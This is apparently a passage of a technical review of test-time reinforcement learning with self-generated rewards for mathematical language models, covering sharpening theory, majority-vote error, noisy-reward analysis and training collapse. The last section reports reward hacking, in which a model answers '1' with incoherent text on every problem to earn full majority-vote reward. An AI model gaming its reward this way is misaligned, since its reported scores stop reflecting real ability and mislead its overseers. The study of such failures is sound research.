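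AIME 2025 largely removes that last concern for Qwen2.5, which was released the year before the exam. *Checking the Checkers* notes that the gains from random rewards mostly disappear on this exam. TTRL still raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score by 11.3 points in Wang and colleagues' experiments and by 9.2 points in Lin and colleagues'. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct gained 7.2 points. Both models are instruction-tuned, and the 11.3- and 7.2-point gains were measured at the final checkpoint, so they avoid most of the problems above.

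Weaker models did not show these gains. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct improved by less than one point on AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct collapsed, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct collapsed in one study and stayed at zero in the other. Qwen3-4B rose from 1.8% to 33.3%, but its low starting scores make the size of that gain doubtful, and Qwen3 was released after the exam, so its training data may include the questions. The best evidence for a real benefit on new problems therefore comes from two Qwen2.5 models on one 30-question exam.

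### Adapting models before comparing them

If part of the gain comes from learning a test's conventions, it could be fairer to adapt every model to the benchmark before comparing them, as Wang and Heckel propose. A model would then not fall behind just because its developer never trained it on that kind of task.

Adaptation can change which model scores higher, so unadapted scores can be misleading about which is better at mathematics. In the original TTRL results, Qwen2.5-7B scored higher than Qwen2.5-32B on AMC and MATH-500 before adaptation. Afterwards, the larger model led on all four benchmarks, as expected from its size. In the experiments of Lin and colleagues, Qwen3-4B started 17 points behind Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on average and finished 15 points ahead.

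The procedure can also distort a comparison, because TTRL helps some models more than others for reasons unrelated to familiarity. It improves models whose first votes are mostly right and harms those that agree on wrong answers. On MMLU-Pro mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct started close together, at 39.5% and 43.5%. After TTRL, the Qwen model scored 10.9% and the Llama model had collapsed, so the adapted scores no longer measured how much mathematics either model knew.

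## Why self-generated rewards sharpen what the model already prefers

TTRL and RENT train without true answers, so any real improvement has to come from information already in the model. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) sets out a theory of how this can work. It starts from the observation that language models are often better at recognising a good response than at producing one. A model can easily compute the probability it gives to a particular response, but finding its most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, which means no efficient general method is known. A model may therefore favour a good response that it seldom produces, and training can make that response common without adding knowledge.

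### What counts as sharpening

Huang and colleagues call this process sharpening. In general, it means moving probability towards the responses that score highest on a reward computed from the original model. Their formal definition uses the simplest such reward, the log-probability of the response. Let $y^*(x)$ be the original model's most probable response to the prompt $x$. A trained model $\hat\pi$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-sharpened if

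$$\Pr_x\big[\hat\pi(y^*(x)\mid x) \ge 1-\delta\big] \ge 1-\epsilon$$

With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, for example, the trained model must give the original model's most likely response a probability of at least 90% on at least 95% of prompts. Even a probability above one half guarantees that a model that picks the likeliest token at every step will produce that response.

The definition of sharpening doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so a fully sharpened model can always be wrong. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to one problem in 40% of its rollouts, and no other answer exceeds 20%. Sharpening raises pass@1 on that problem from 40% towards 100%, which helps anyone who asks for a single answer. But a vote among enough rollouts from the original model would have found the same answer. On a second problem, the correct answer appears in 10% of rollouts and a wrong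 one in 40%, so sharpening lowers pass@1 from 10% towards zero. A model that learned to solve this second problem would have gained a new ability, at least compared with voting among the original model's rollouts.

Sharpening also depends on what the model samples. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, the average over prompts of $1/\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x)\mid x)$, where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the original model and $y^*(x)$ is its favourite response to prompt $x$. If that response has a probability of one in 1,000, the model needs 1,000 samples on average to produce it. They prove that for any method that only samples responses and reads their probabilities, the number of samples needed in the worst case grows roughly in proportion to this coefficient. Voting on final answers needs fewer samples, because many different solutions can lead to the same answer.

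### How a majority vote multiplies the odds

He and colleagues derived what a majority-vote reward does to a single question. They use the standard objective of expected reward minus a KL penalty:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The solution comes from multiplying each response's reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and dividing by the total, $Z$, so that the probabilities again add up to 1:

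$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The policy $\pi^*$ is optimal because the objective equals $\beta\log Z - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$.

A majority-vote reward is either 1 or 0. Before the division by $Z$, every response that ends in the majority answer gains a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ and every other response keeps its old weight. If the majority answer had a share $p$ of the probability, its new share $p^*$ satisfies

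$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each full optimisation thus multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor. Take $\beta = 1$, which makes the factor about 2.72, and a question on which the model answers 204 with probability 0.40 and 113 with probability 0.30. The remaining 0.30 covers various other answers. If the latest policy becomes the reference after each round, and 204 wins every vote, the shares change as follows:

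| Round | 204 | 113 | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The calculation is the same whichever answer is correct, so accuracy on this question rises from 40% to 93% if the true answer is 204 and falls from 30% to 3% if it is 113.

The factor is also the same for every solution that reaches 204, so their relative probabilities do not change. If flawed solutions account for a quarter of the probability of 204 at the start, they still account for a quarter at the end.

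Resetting the reference matters in this example. With a fixed reference and $\beta = 1$, the share of 204 could not exceed 0.64, however long training lasted. But penalties in practice are far weaker. At the weight of 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, the factor is $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion, so even a fixed reference allows near certainty. This may partly explain why the KL penalty that He and colleagues tried, with a weight of 0.005, delayed collapse so little.

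Their default training runs had no KL penalty, so the $\beta$ in the formula does not match any setting in those runs. *Co-RL* (2026) covers this case for a question with two possible answers, using GRPO's normalised advantages. It proves that the expected update always favours the answer that is currently more probable. With three rollouts and answers at 60% and 40%, the more probable answer wins the vote two to one in 43.2% of groups and loses two to one in 28.8%. These two outcomes produce updates of equal size in opposite directions, and unanimous groups produce no update, so on average the more probable answer gains.

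### What the convergence theorem needs

The main theorem in He et al. extends the calculation to many rounds. It assumes that the same answer wins every vote and that its share rises at every step. Under these assumptions, the share converges to 1 at a geometric rate, so the model ends up giving only the first majority answer.

A rising share alone does not guarantee this. A share that goes from 0.40 to 0.50, 0.55, 0.575 and so on, with each gain half the size of the last, rises forever but never passes 0.60. The proof in the paper's appendix therefore makes the stronger assumption that every update covers at least some fixed fraction $\eta_{\min} > 0$ of the distance to that round's optimum, which rules out updates that shrink to zero in this way.

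One inequality in the proof is also reversed. It implies that the share's distance from 1 shrinks at least as fast early in training as near the end, but in the example above, where the distance is multiplied by 0.59, 0.47 and 0.41 in the three rounds, it shrinks more slowly at first. This error is easy to fix because the share never falls below its starting value, so that value gives a valid minimum speed and the convergence is still geometric. The stated rate of $e^{-1/\beta}$, or 0.37 for $\beta = 1$, applies only near the end, and only if each update reaches the optimum. If each update goes a tenth of the way there, the factor near the end is about 0.94.

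The assumption of a stable majority is harder to justify. He and colleagues tested it by training on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per vote. The leading answers began with shares between 6.6% and 15.1%. None lost the lead, and after 50 steps all had at least 98.5%. A small lead can therefore grow into near certainty when the vote is precise. With eight rollouts, the default in their main experiments, an answer with a share of 6.6% would be absent from 58% of groups, so it would lose most votes.

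Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) reach the same limit in *PowerFlow* without assuming a stable majority. They assume instead that every answer starts with nonzero probability and that one is more likely than any other. They also replace the reward from each actual vote with its expected value, which removes the randomness.

*SIMIT* (2026), a paper on adapting models that take images as well as text, accounts for chance in the voting. It considers a single question and assumes that each update reaches the exact optimum. If the model's favourite answer starts with at least 75% of the probability and each vote uses 32 rollouts, that answer has at least a 98% chance of remaining the favourite through ten rounds, whether it is right or wrong. The guarantee relies on the favourite winning more than half the votes each time, so it is of little use for questions where the leading answer's share is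 40% or less.

### Confidence rewards and a different favourite

To extend the argument beyond voting, He and colleagues express most self-generated rewards in terms of cross-entropy, a measure of how badly one probability distribution predicts another. They then consider rewards that always give a more probable response a higher score. If response $y$ earns $\Delta$ more than response $y'$, the optimum multiplies the ratio of $y$'s probability to that of $y'$ by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. The more probable response becomes even more probable relative to the other, so its reward stays higher in the next round.

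He et al. call this a proof sketch and exclude self-certainty, which can give a high score to an improbable response. Rewards that average over tokens have the same problem, since the less probable of two responses can have the higher average, as in the earlier example with a short and a long response. The proof therefore doesn't cover all such methods, although the paper claims that they all converge towards sharpening the initial distribution.

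An exact result exists for one confidence reward, the log-probability of the whole response under the reference policy. Huang and colleagues show that the optimum is then a power of the reference distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the update squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. A response that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely, then 16 times as likely after a second round that uses the updated model as the reference.

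This kind of sharpening can lead to a different answer from a vote. Suppose a model has only three possible solutions to a problem. One has a probability of 0.40 and ends in 113, and the other two have a probability of 0.30 each and end in 204. The favourite response ends in 113, but the favourite answer is 204. With $\beta = 1$ and a new reference each round, the two rewards move the probability of 204 in opposite directions:

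| Probability of 204 | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-vote reward | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Log-probability reward | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.17 |

What the model "already prefers" therefore depends on whether one compares whole responses or final answers. Neither the preferred response nor the preferred answer is necessarily correct. Huang and colleagues found some support for comparing whole responses when they sampled solutions to MATH problems from Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model. Correct solutions had noticeably higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones.

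### Two sources of error in a vote

The sharpening results explain where training leads once an answer has won. Wang and colleagues analyse how often the winning answer is wrong. They express their distinction between sampling noise and a wrong favourite answer as a formula. For simplicity, they assume that each question has only two possible answers and that the number of rollouts, $m$, is odd.

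Let $B$ be 1 if the population majority, meaning the model's most probable answer, is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let $V$ be the probability of a sampling error, in which the vote among $m$ rollouts picks the other answer. The probability that the vote is wrong is

$$U = B + (1-2B)\,V$$

If the population majority is right, $U = V$, and the vote is wrong only when the sample's majority differs from the population's. If the population majority is wrong, $U = 1 - V$, and the vote is right only when the two differ.

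Sampling error shrinks exponentially as the number of rollouts grows. If each rollout is correct with probability $\rho$, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives

$$V \le e^{-2m(\rho-1/2)^2}$$

The table compares this bound with exact binomial probabilities for two questions, one where each rollout has a 60% chance of being correct and one where the chance is 40%.

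| Rollouts | Vote error at 60% | Bound at 60% | Vote error at 40% | Bound at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | at most 98.0% | 60.0% | at least 2.0% |
| 9 | 26.7% | at most 83.5% | 73.3% | at least 16.5% |
| 25 | 15.4% | at most 60.7% | 84.6% | at least 39.3% |
| 65 | 5.1% | at most 27.3% | 94.9% | at least 72.7% |

With 65 rollouts, the bound overstates the sampling error more than fivefold, so it is a poor guide to how many rollouts a vote needs. But it correctly indicates that more rollouts make the vote more likely to be right on the first question and more likely to be wrong on the second.

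On a benchmark where 70% of the questions are of the first kind and 30% are of the second, pass@1 is 54%. A majority vote over 65 rollouts gets 68% right, and adding more rollouts cannot raise the vote above 70%. If training made the model always give the population majority answer to each question, pass@1 would also reach 70%. Of that 16-point gain, 14 points would only bring a single sample up to the accuracy of the 65-rollout vote.

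Adding more training questions does not remove the error either. Wang and colleagues bound the error of a model trained on preference pairs built from such votes. One term in their bound shrinks as the number of pairs grows, but the average vote error stays. When they raised the number of rollouts from 16 to 32 and then 64 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on AMC, the pseudo-labels and the measured accuracy both became steadier, as the theory predicts for sampling error.

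Real questions usually have more than two possible answers, so the correct answer wins in the long run if it is more common than each wrong answer. A share of 17% is enough if no wrong answer has more than 12%, but with a gap this narrow, a wrong answer will often be the most common one in a small sample.

### Close contests between two answers

Wang and colleagues analyse one update at a time, with the model held fixed. Over several updates, sampling error can make a wrong answer the model's most probable one. If the correct answer leads narrowly and loses a few early votes, each loss makes the wrong answer more probable, until it overtakes the correct one and starts to win votes because it is more probable.

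Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate how often the second-placed answer wins such a contest. They first treat the answers as separately adjustable, so that an update to one does not disturb the others. When two answers lead the rest and start close together, the chance that the runner-up wins is approximately

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

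where $g$ is the initial gap between the two on a log-odds scale, $\eta$ is the size of each training step, $\bar\sigma$ measures the accumulated noise of the votes, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In their illustration, with ten options and eight rollouts per vote, the runner-up wins in 30% of simulated runs. By the same formula, a step a quarter as large would cut this to about 15%, because it doubles the gap relative to the noise. Smaller steps help the initial leader, whether or not it is correct.

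In a neural network, the answers share weights, so an update to one answer also changes the others. If pushing down the less popular answers lowers one of the two leaders more than the other, the answer that starts ahead may be the more likely one to lose. Hwang and colleagues could fit a formula that ignored this effect to their experiments only by multiplying the step size by 12 to 40.

They tested their full theory on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro with three models. Before training, they measured how strongly the answers were coupled and predicted which answer the model would settle on for each question. These predictions beat a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes, even when up to 64 questions shared the same weights. In the runs they continued for 300 steps, the models settled on an answer for 1,792 questions and did not later switch on any of them. The theory covers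 only single-token answers, so it does not yet apply to long mathematical solutions.

The model uses the same weights for every question, so training on one question can also change its answers to others. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) finds that majority-vote errors on different questions mostly do not accumulate within a batch, so results about one question in isolation are not enough to determine what happens on a whole benchmark.

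### Why votes cannot reveal a wrong majority

No calculation based on the votes alone can identify the harmful cases before training, because a right majority and a wrong one can produce the same votes. Take the earlier question about a round trip at 30 km/h and 60 km/h, where the tempting answer is 45 and the correct one is 40. If a second question has the car drive for one hour at each speed instead, 45 is correct. Suppose a model answers 45 in 70% of its rollouts and 40 in the other 30% on both questions. The votes have the same distribution, but the majority is wrong on the first question and right on the second. More rollouts would only measure the same 70% more precisely.

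The same argument applies to entropy or any other confidence score if the model is as sure of its wrong answer as it would be of a right one. Wang and colleagues therefore say that a wrong population majority generally cannot be identified without outside supervision. Their method uses the level of agreement only to judge whether a vote would change if the model sampled again.

Agreement among a model's answers can still be informative on average. When PaLM answered arithmetic questions, an answer given by a large majority of its samples was usually right. But that result covers one model and one kind of question, and the researchers needed the true answers to establish it. On a new subject, the same model's answers could agree just as strongly and be right far less often.

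He and colleagues propose an indicator that seems to avoid this problem. Their "model collapse step" is the point in a majority-vote training run at which reward accuracy, the share of rollouts that receive the reward the true answer would have given them, falls below 1%. Across seven models, a later collapse predicted larger gains from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training. The test does require true answers to measure reward accuracy, although the researchers say it needs none. Only the majority-vote training can run without them.

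### Consequences for distribution shift

For a single question, the method helps when the model's most likely answer is still correct on the new kind of input. A shift can do harm even if the model keeps most of its ability. Suppose that on familiar inputs the correct answer to a typical question has a share of 45% and the most common wrong answer has 35%, and that a change of subject or language reverses the two. Before adaptation, pass@1 on that question falls by only ten points, from 45% to 35%. Full sharpening raises pass@1 to 100% on the familiar question but lowers it to zero on the shifted one.

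Low agreement after a shift indicates that the votes are unstable, but high agreement can occur even when the answers are wrong, because a model may misinterpret a question the same way in every sample. No statistic computed without labels can establish that the model still prefers correct answers. A small set of labelled questions from the new domain can be used to estimate how often the majority answer is correct. With 100 randomly chosen questions, the estimate will usually be within ten percentage points of the true rate for that domain.

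## Whether a model can end up better than its own first vote

Zuo and colleagues report that TTRL can raise a model's single-sample accuracy above the accuracy of its original majority vote. On AMC, the average over 16 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended more than 20 points above the original model's maj@16. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also finished above its original maj@64 on every benchmark they tried, and a vote among the adapted model's answers was more accurate still. These gains exceed the limit that the theory of sharpening seems to imply. If training only makes a model commit to the answers it already favours, single-sample accuracy should stop rising when it reaches the level of the original majority vote.

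The TTRL paper also reports a run in which the larger model was trained on MATH-500 with the true answers as rewards. Its accuracy curve stayed close to TTRL's. The paper calls this run an empirical upper bound, but the bound holds only for the same amount of training, because a model trained for long enough on 500 known answers could get nearly all of them right. The close match is easier to explain than the AMC result. When most majority answers are correct, the vote and the answer key give the same rewards on most questions. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, random rewards alone gave this model about three-quarters of the gain it got from true answers.

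If training makes a model answer each question the same way every time, its final accuracy is the accuracy of its first vote, plus the share of questions on which its most common answer changed from wrong to right, minus the share on which it changed from right to wrong. A model whose first vote got 50 of 100 questions right could reach 60 by gaining 14 and losing 4.

### How good the first vote was

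In the main results, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B finished at 48.9% on AMC. If that is the score in the comparison, the original vote was right on less than 29% of the problems. A single sample was right 28.6% of the time, so voting among 16 samples would have added almost nothing, which is unusual. On AIME 2024, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% for a single sample to 37% for the first vote among 64.

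Unfinished responses could explain the weak AMC vote. The published pseudo-code does not exclude responses without an answer, so "no answer" may have won the vote on some questions. Part of the 20-point margin would then come from an artificially low starting vote.

The AIME figures suggest a much smaller margin. Qwen2.5-Math-7B finished at 40.2%, about three points, or one problem out of 30, above its first vote. Its single-sample accuracy rose by 27 points, but the first 24 only brought it up to the level of that vote. This is hard to reconcile with the "considerable margin" over maj@64 that Zuo and colleagues report for the same model. Sampling temperature may account for some of the difference, since they collected votes at 1.0 and ran their main evaluations at 0.6.

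In their study of majority-vote reliability, Wang and colleagues tracked individual problems instead of averages. They listed the MATH-500 problems that each model's first vote got right, then checked how many the adapted model solved. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved about 90% of the problems on its list, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct solved nearly all of them. Each model also solved some problems that its first vote had gotten wrong, so the first vote is "not a strict performance upper bound", but each also failed some that the vote had gotten right. Both models are instruction-tuned, so they had less to gain than a base model from learning to finish and format an answer.

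### Taking the vote again

Zuo and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to repeating the vote, which can become more accurate as the model improves. In their AMC run, pass@1 and maj@16 did rise together.

However, new votes can produce a large net gain only after something else has made correct answers more common. When a wrong answer has a clear lead, most new votes widen that lead, and when the vote is close, chance can help or hurt.

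### Correct rewards from a wrong label

One possible explanation is that the rewards are much more accurate than the labels. Label accuracy is the share of questions whose pseudo-label is the true answer. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B started training on AIME 2024, its label accuracy was 37% but its reward accuracy was 92%. Label accuracy rarely passed 50% during training, while reward accuracy stayed above 75%.

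The gap comes from what Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit". If the true answer is 204, the pseudo-label is 113 and a rollout ends in 87, the rollout earns 0. That is the correct reward, even though the program compared the rollout with the wrong number. On a question with a wrong pseudo-label, the program makes only two kinds of mistake: it rewards rollouts that match the label and withholds the reward from rollouts that reach the true answer. If these make up shares $m$ and $c$ of the group, the reward accuracy on that question is

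$$1 - m - c$$

Scattered wrong answers keep both shares small, and this model's most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of the responses. The researchers argue that a weaker model can have more accurate rewards because its mistakes are more scattered. They regard this as a reliable basis for learning.

A small example shows the problem with that argument. Suppose none of eight rollouts reaches the correct answer, 204. Two end in 113 and the other six in six different numbers. The vote picks 113, so two rollouts wrongly earn 1 and six correctly earn 0, for a reward accuracy of 75%. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. GRPO gives the two rollouts that ended in 113 an advantage of +1.73 each and the other six −0.58 each, so the only answer it reinforces is wrong. With an answer key, all eight would have earned 0 and the reward would have produced no update.

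The six negative pushes don't necessarily help the correct answer either. Suppose the model gives 113 a probability of 24%, the six other wrong answers 12% each, and the correct answer, 204, the remaining 4%. For simplicity, suppose also that the answers can be adjusted separately, and that the update adds a tenth of each answer's total advantage to its log-probability before rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. The probability of 113 then rises to 32%, and that of 204 falls to 3.8%.

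High reward accuracy is also easy to achieve when correct answers are rare. Only 12.9% of the model's responses on AIME were correct, so giving every response a reward of 0 would be right about 87% of the time, but the model would learn nothing from it. TTRL's reward accuracy of 92% is only five points higher.

The published figures are enough to estimate where the rewards went. Per 1,000 rollouts at the start of training, they imply roughly the following:

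| | Rewarded | Not rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 108 | 21 |
| Wrong answer | 58 | 813 |

These numbers are approximate because the 12.9% may come from a different sampling temperature. They show that about a third of the rewarded rollouts were wrong. Even so, 92% of the rewards were right, because many of them were zeros correctly given to wrong answers.

### What the theory of noisy rewards adds

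A better measure than reward accuracy is how well the rewards separate right answers from wrong ones. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse GRPO with an unreliable checker using Youden's index:

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of correct rollouts that earn the reward, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of wrong rollouts that earn it. A perfect checker has $J = 1$ and a coin toss has $J = 0$. If $p$ is the probability of a wrong answer to a question, the simplest version of their model gives its rate of change as

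$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. All the other factors are positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. When $J$ is positive, wrong answers die out, and noise only slows this down. When $J$ is negative, they take over.

To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python programming tasks and flipped the test results at random. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of tasks.

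| Correct solutions rewarded | Wrong solutions rewarded | $J$ | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Even a checker that missed 70% of correct solutions improved the model, but a slightly misleading one nearly eliminated the model's ability. According to the paper, overlong responses, which automatically earned 0, may have worsened the second result. The runs lasted only two passes over the data, so they support the predicted direction but cannot confirm that noisy and clean rewards lead to the same final accuracy.

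For a majority vote, $J$ depends on whether the majority is right on the question. When it is right, every correct rollout gets the reward and no wrong one does, so $J = 1$. When it is wrong, no correct rollout gets the reward and some wrong ones do, so $J$ is negative (−0.25 in the example with 113). Lucky hits bring $J$ closer to zero by lowering the false positive rate, but they cannot make it positive, so they slow the damage on such a question without reversing it. This effect weakens as more rollouts agree on the wrong answer.

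In the AIME estimate above, the reward errors all fall on questions where the majority answer is wrong. Applied to each question separately, the theory therefore predicts that accuracy will rise to 100% where the first vote was right and fall to zero elsewhere, which gives the original ceiling again. Pooling the questions hides this pattern. Across all of them, about 84% of correct rollouts and 7% of wrong ones earned the reward, so $J$ was about 0.77. If the errors were spread at random, as in the programming experiment, the theory would predict learning on every question the model can sometimes answer.

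*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes a similar contrast in programming, using test suites with natural errors instead of artificial ones. The suites still separated right solutions from wrong ones on average, and wrong solutions did not become more common overall. But close to half of the reward that leaked through went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on certain tasks. A favourable average is therefore weak evidence about individual tasks. In TTRL, questions where the majority answer is wrong can benefit from a favourable average only if training on the other questions improves the answers to them.

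### Learning from one question and improving on another

When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems one at a time with a confidence reward, only three answers changed between right and wrong. On the two problems the model corrected, its most likely answer was wrong at first, but the rollout with the highest reward was usually right during training. These corrections therefore followed a reward that already favored the right answer.

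The researchers then chose six problems on which the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong. They trained a separate copy of the model on each problem for 100 passes, with eight rollouts per pass, and tested each copy on two problems it had not trained on. Both answers went from wrong to right. Training on one problem with mostly wrong rewards can therefore improve the answer to another.

But the two test problems were the same two on which the model had corrected its answers when it trained on them directly. The model was already more confident in correct solutions to both. Training on almost anything may have made it more likely to give the responses it was confident in, which would help on these problems and hurt on others where the confident response is wrong. Two hand-picked problems cannot show how often such training would help or hurt.

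In a larger experiment with majority-vote rewards, the researchers sampled 64 responses to each of about 17,000 problems and selected problems on which the majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. They trained the same model on 32 of these, with eight rollouts per vote. In a few early steps, one or two of the votes were correct. After 100 steps none were, and the model was converging on its wrong answers. Even so, its scores on AIME 2024 and AMC rose.

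Lucky hits are an unlikely explanation here. More than 40% of the responses matched the wrong label, so reward accuracy on these problems would start below 60% and fall as agreement grew. The model could not have learned the correct answers to the training problems from rewards that were almost always wrong. Its scores must have improved because of something that carried over from wrong solutions, such as finishing within the length limit, putting the answer in the required format, or committing to one line of reasoning.

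He and colleagues attribute the lack of damage to the small number of problems. After 600 steps on 32 ordinary problems from the same set, the KL divergence from the original model was only 0.057, and it was about twice as large with 512 problems. They suggest that the model overfits to a few problems without changing much elsewhere. This could explain why the model kept its general ability, but not why its scores rose. Shao and colleagues had found large gains from deliberately wrong rewards on another Qwen base model, so a run with random rewards on the same 32 problems would be a useful control.

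Transfer also occurs under more ordinary conditions. Adapting Qwen3-1.7B-Base to 40 AMC problems improved its score on AIME 2024 as well, and Zuo and colleagues found that adapting Qwen2.5-Math-7B to one benchmark raised its accuracy on the others. Transfer is therefore the most plausible way for a model to beat its first vote. The gains may come from better mathematical reasoning, which would amount to learning new mathematics, or only from better use of the answer format, since either would raise scores on every benchmark.

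### Questions learned and questions lost

Lin and colleagues tried to separate learning from sharpening by classifying individual problems. They classed 0.7% as learned and 21.6% as degraded, or "corrupted from correct to incorrect", a ratio of 1 to 31. They conclude that the accuracy gains are largely an illusion of learning.

Their definitions do not quite support that wording. For each problem, they compared the average share of correct responses over the first three checkpoints with the average over the last five.

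| Category | Correct responses at the start | Correct responses at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Already solved | At least 70% | At least 60% |
| Learned | Below 15% | At least 50% |
| Degraded | At least 50% | More than 20 points lower |
| Marginally degraded | 15% to 70% | More than 15 points lower |
| Marginally stable | 15% to 70% | Higher, or at most 15 points lower |
| Always wrong | Below 15% | Below 50% |

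A problem whose accuracy falls from 95% to 70% counts as degraded, although the correct answer would still win a vote. It also meets the conditions for "already solved", so the categories overlap. A rise from 20% to 100% counts as marginally stable, which the paper describes as no significant change. The "learned" column therefore mostly leaves out TTRL's main benefit, which is turning an answer the model sometimes gives into one it always gives. This is one reason average accuracy can rise while degraded problems far outnumber learned ones.

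The categories also miss some of the most relevant cases. If the correct answer starts with 30% of the responses, a wrong answer starts with 40%, and the correct answer ends with 100%, the model has beaten its first vote. But the problem does not count as learned, because the correct answer's share did not start below 15%. The 0.7% is an estimate of how often the model solved problems it almost never got right before, not of how often it overturned a wrong first vote.

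The results for MATH-500 differ enormously between models:

| Model | Already solved | Learned | Degraded | Reported pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2.8% | 0.2% | 53.8% | 43.9 → 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.0% | 0.6% | 13.8% | 77.2 → 81.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 52.9 → 89.1 |

Qwen3-4B gained 36 points, although almost no problems counted as learned. This may be partly because the starting figure averages three checkpoints and so can include improvements from early in training. A model that quickly learns to finish its answers would then appear to have solved most problems at the start.

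Most of the degraded cases come from one run. Three models were tested on the 500 problems of MATH-500 and the 30 of AIME 2025, making 1,590 cases. About 343 of these (21.6%) degraded, and 269 of those came from Llama on MATH-500. Without that run, the degraded share falls to about 7%. Lin and colleagues found that the damage was greatest when a model was good enough to produce plausible wrong answers but too weak to recover from them. AIME 2025 was far too hard for Llama, which got almost every problem wrong from start to finish and so had few correct answers to lose.

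In the Llama run on MATH-500, the share of correct responses to the problems labelled "degraded" fell by 63 points on average, so it could not have ended above 37%. This is hard to reconcile with the reported rise in pass@1 to 52.1%. Even if every other category ended as high as its definition and average change allow, overall accuracy at the end of training would be about 31%. The higher score may come from an earlier checkpoint or a separate run. If it is from an earlier checkpoint, the model improved at first and then lost much of the ability it had before adaptation.

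## Why training can collapse while the reward keeps rising

Collapse, in which accuracy falls permanently while the reward stays high or rises, is a form of reward hacking. With majority-vote rewards, the simplest hack is to give the same answer to every question. If a model always answers 1, all its rollouts agree and each earns the full reward, just as if the model had solved every problem. All the advantages in GRPO are then zero, so the reward contributes no gradient. Only a KL penalty would still pull the model back toward the reference model.

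Accuracy can fall towards zero across a whole benchmark only if training on some questions changes the answers to others, which can happen because the model uses the same weights for every question. If training sharpened the model's answers to each question separately, accuracy would stay near that of the first vote.

### A model that answers 1 to everything

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority-vote rewards on three sets of problems. Each training step used 16 problems, with 32 rollouts per problem and a weak KL penalty. They tested the model on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, and compared each run with one whose rewards were based on the true answers.

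| Training set | Problems | Result with majority-vote rewards |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 1983–2023 | 919 | Similar to or better than true answers over ten passes |
| MATH | 12,000 | Similar to true answers at first, with a collapse after more than two passes |
| DAPO | 17,398 | A peak at 400 to 600 steps, then a collapse |

DAPO consists mainly of competition problems and is harder than MATH. At its peak, the model's accuracy was roughly double its original accuracy and about 75% of the final accuracy achieved by training on true answers. One pass over DAPO takes about 1,090 steps, so the decline began before the model had seen every problem once. The AIME run lasted only about 570 steps because the dataset has just 919 problems, so it is weaker evidence of stability than its ten passes suggest.

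When accuracy on DAPO fell, the reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every problem with incoherent text followed by the boxed answer 1. The reward depends only on the final answer, so nothing discouraged the incoherent text. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO but stayed stable on MATH.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. The simplest was to stop training early, using a validation set made up of 1% of DAPO (about 174 problems) with true answers. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all the test sets, so they could have used any of them to choose a good stopping point.

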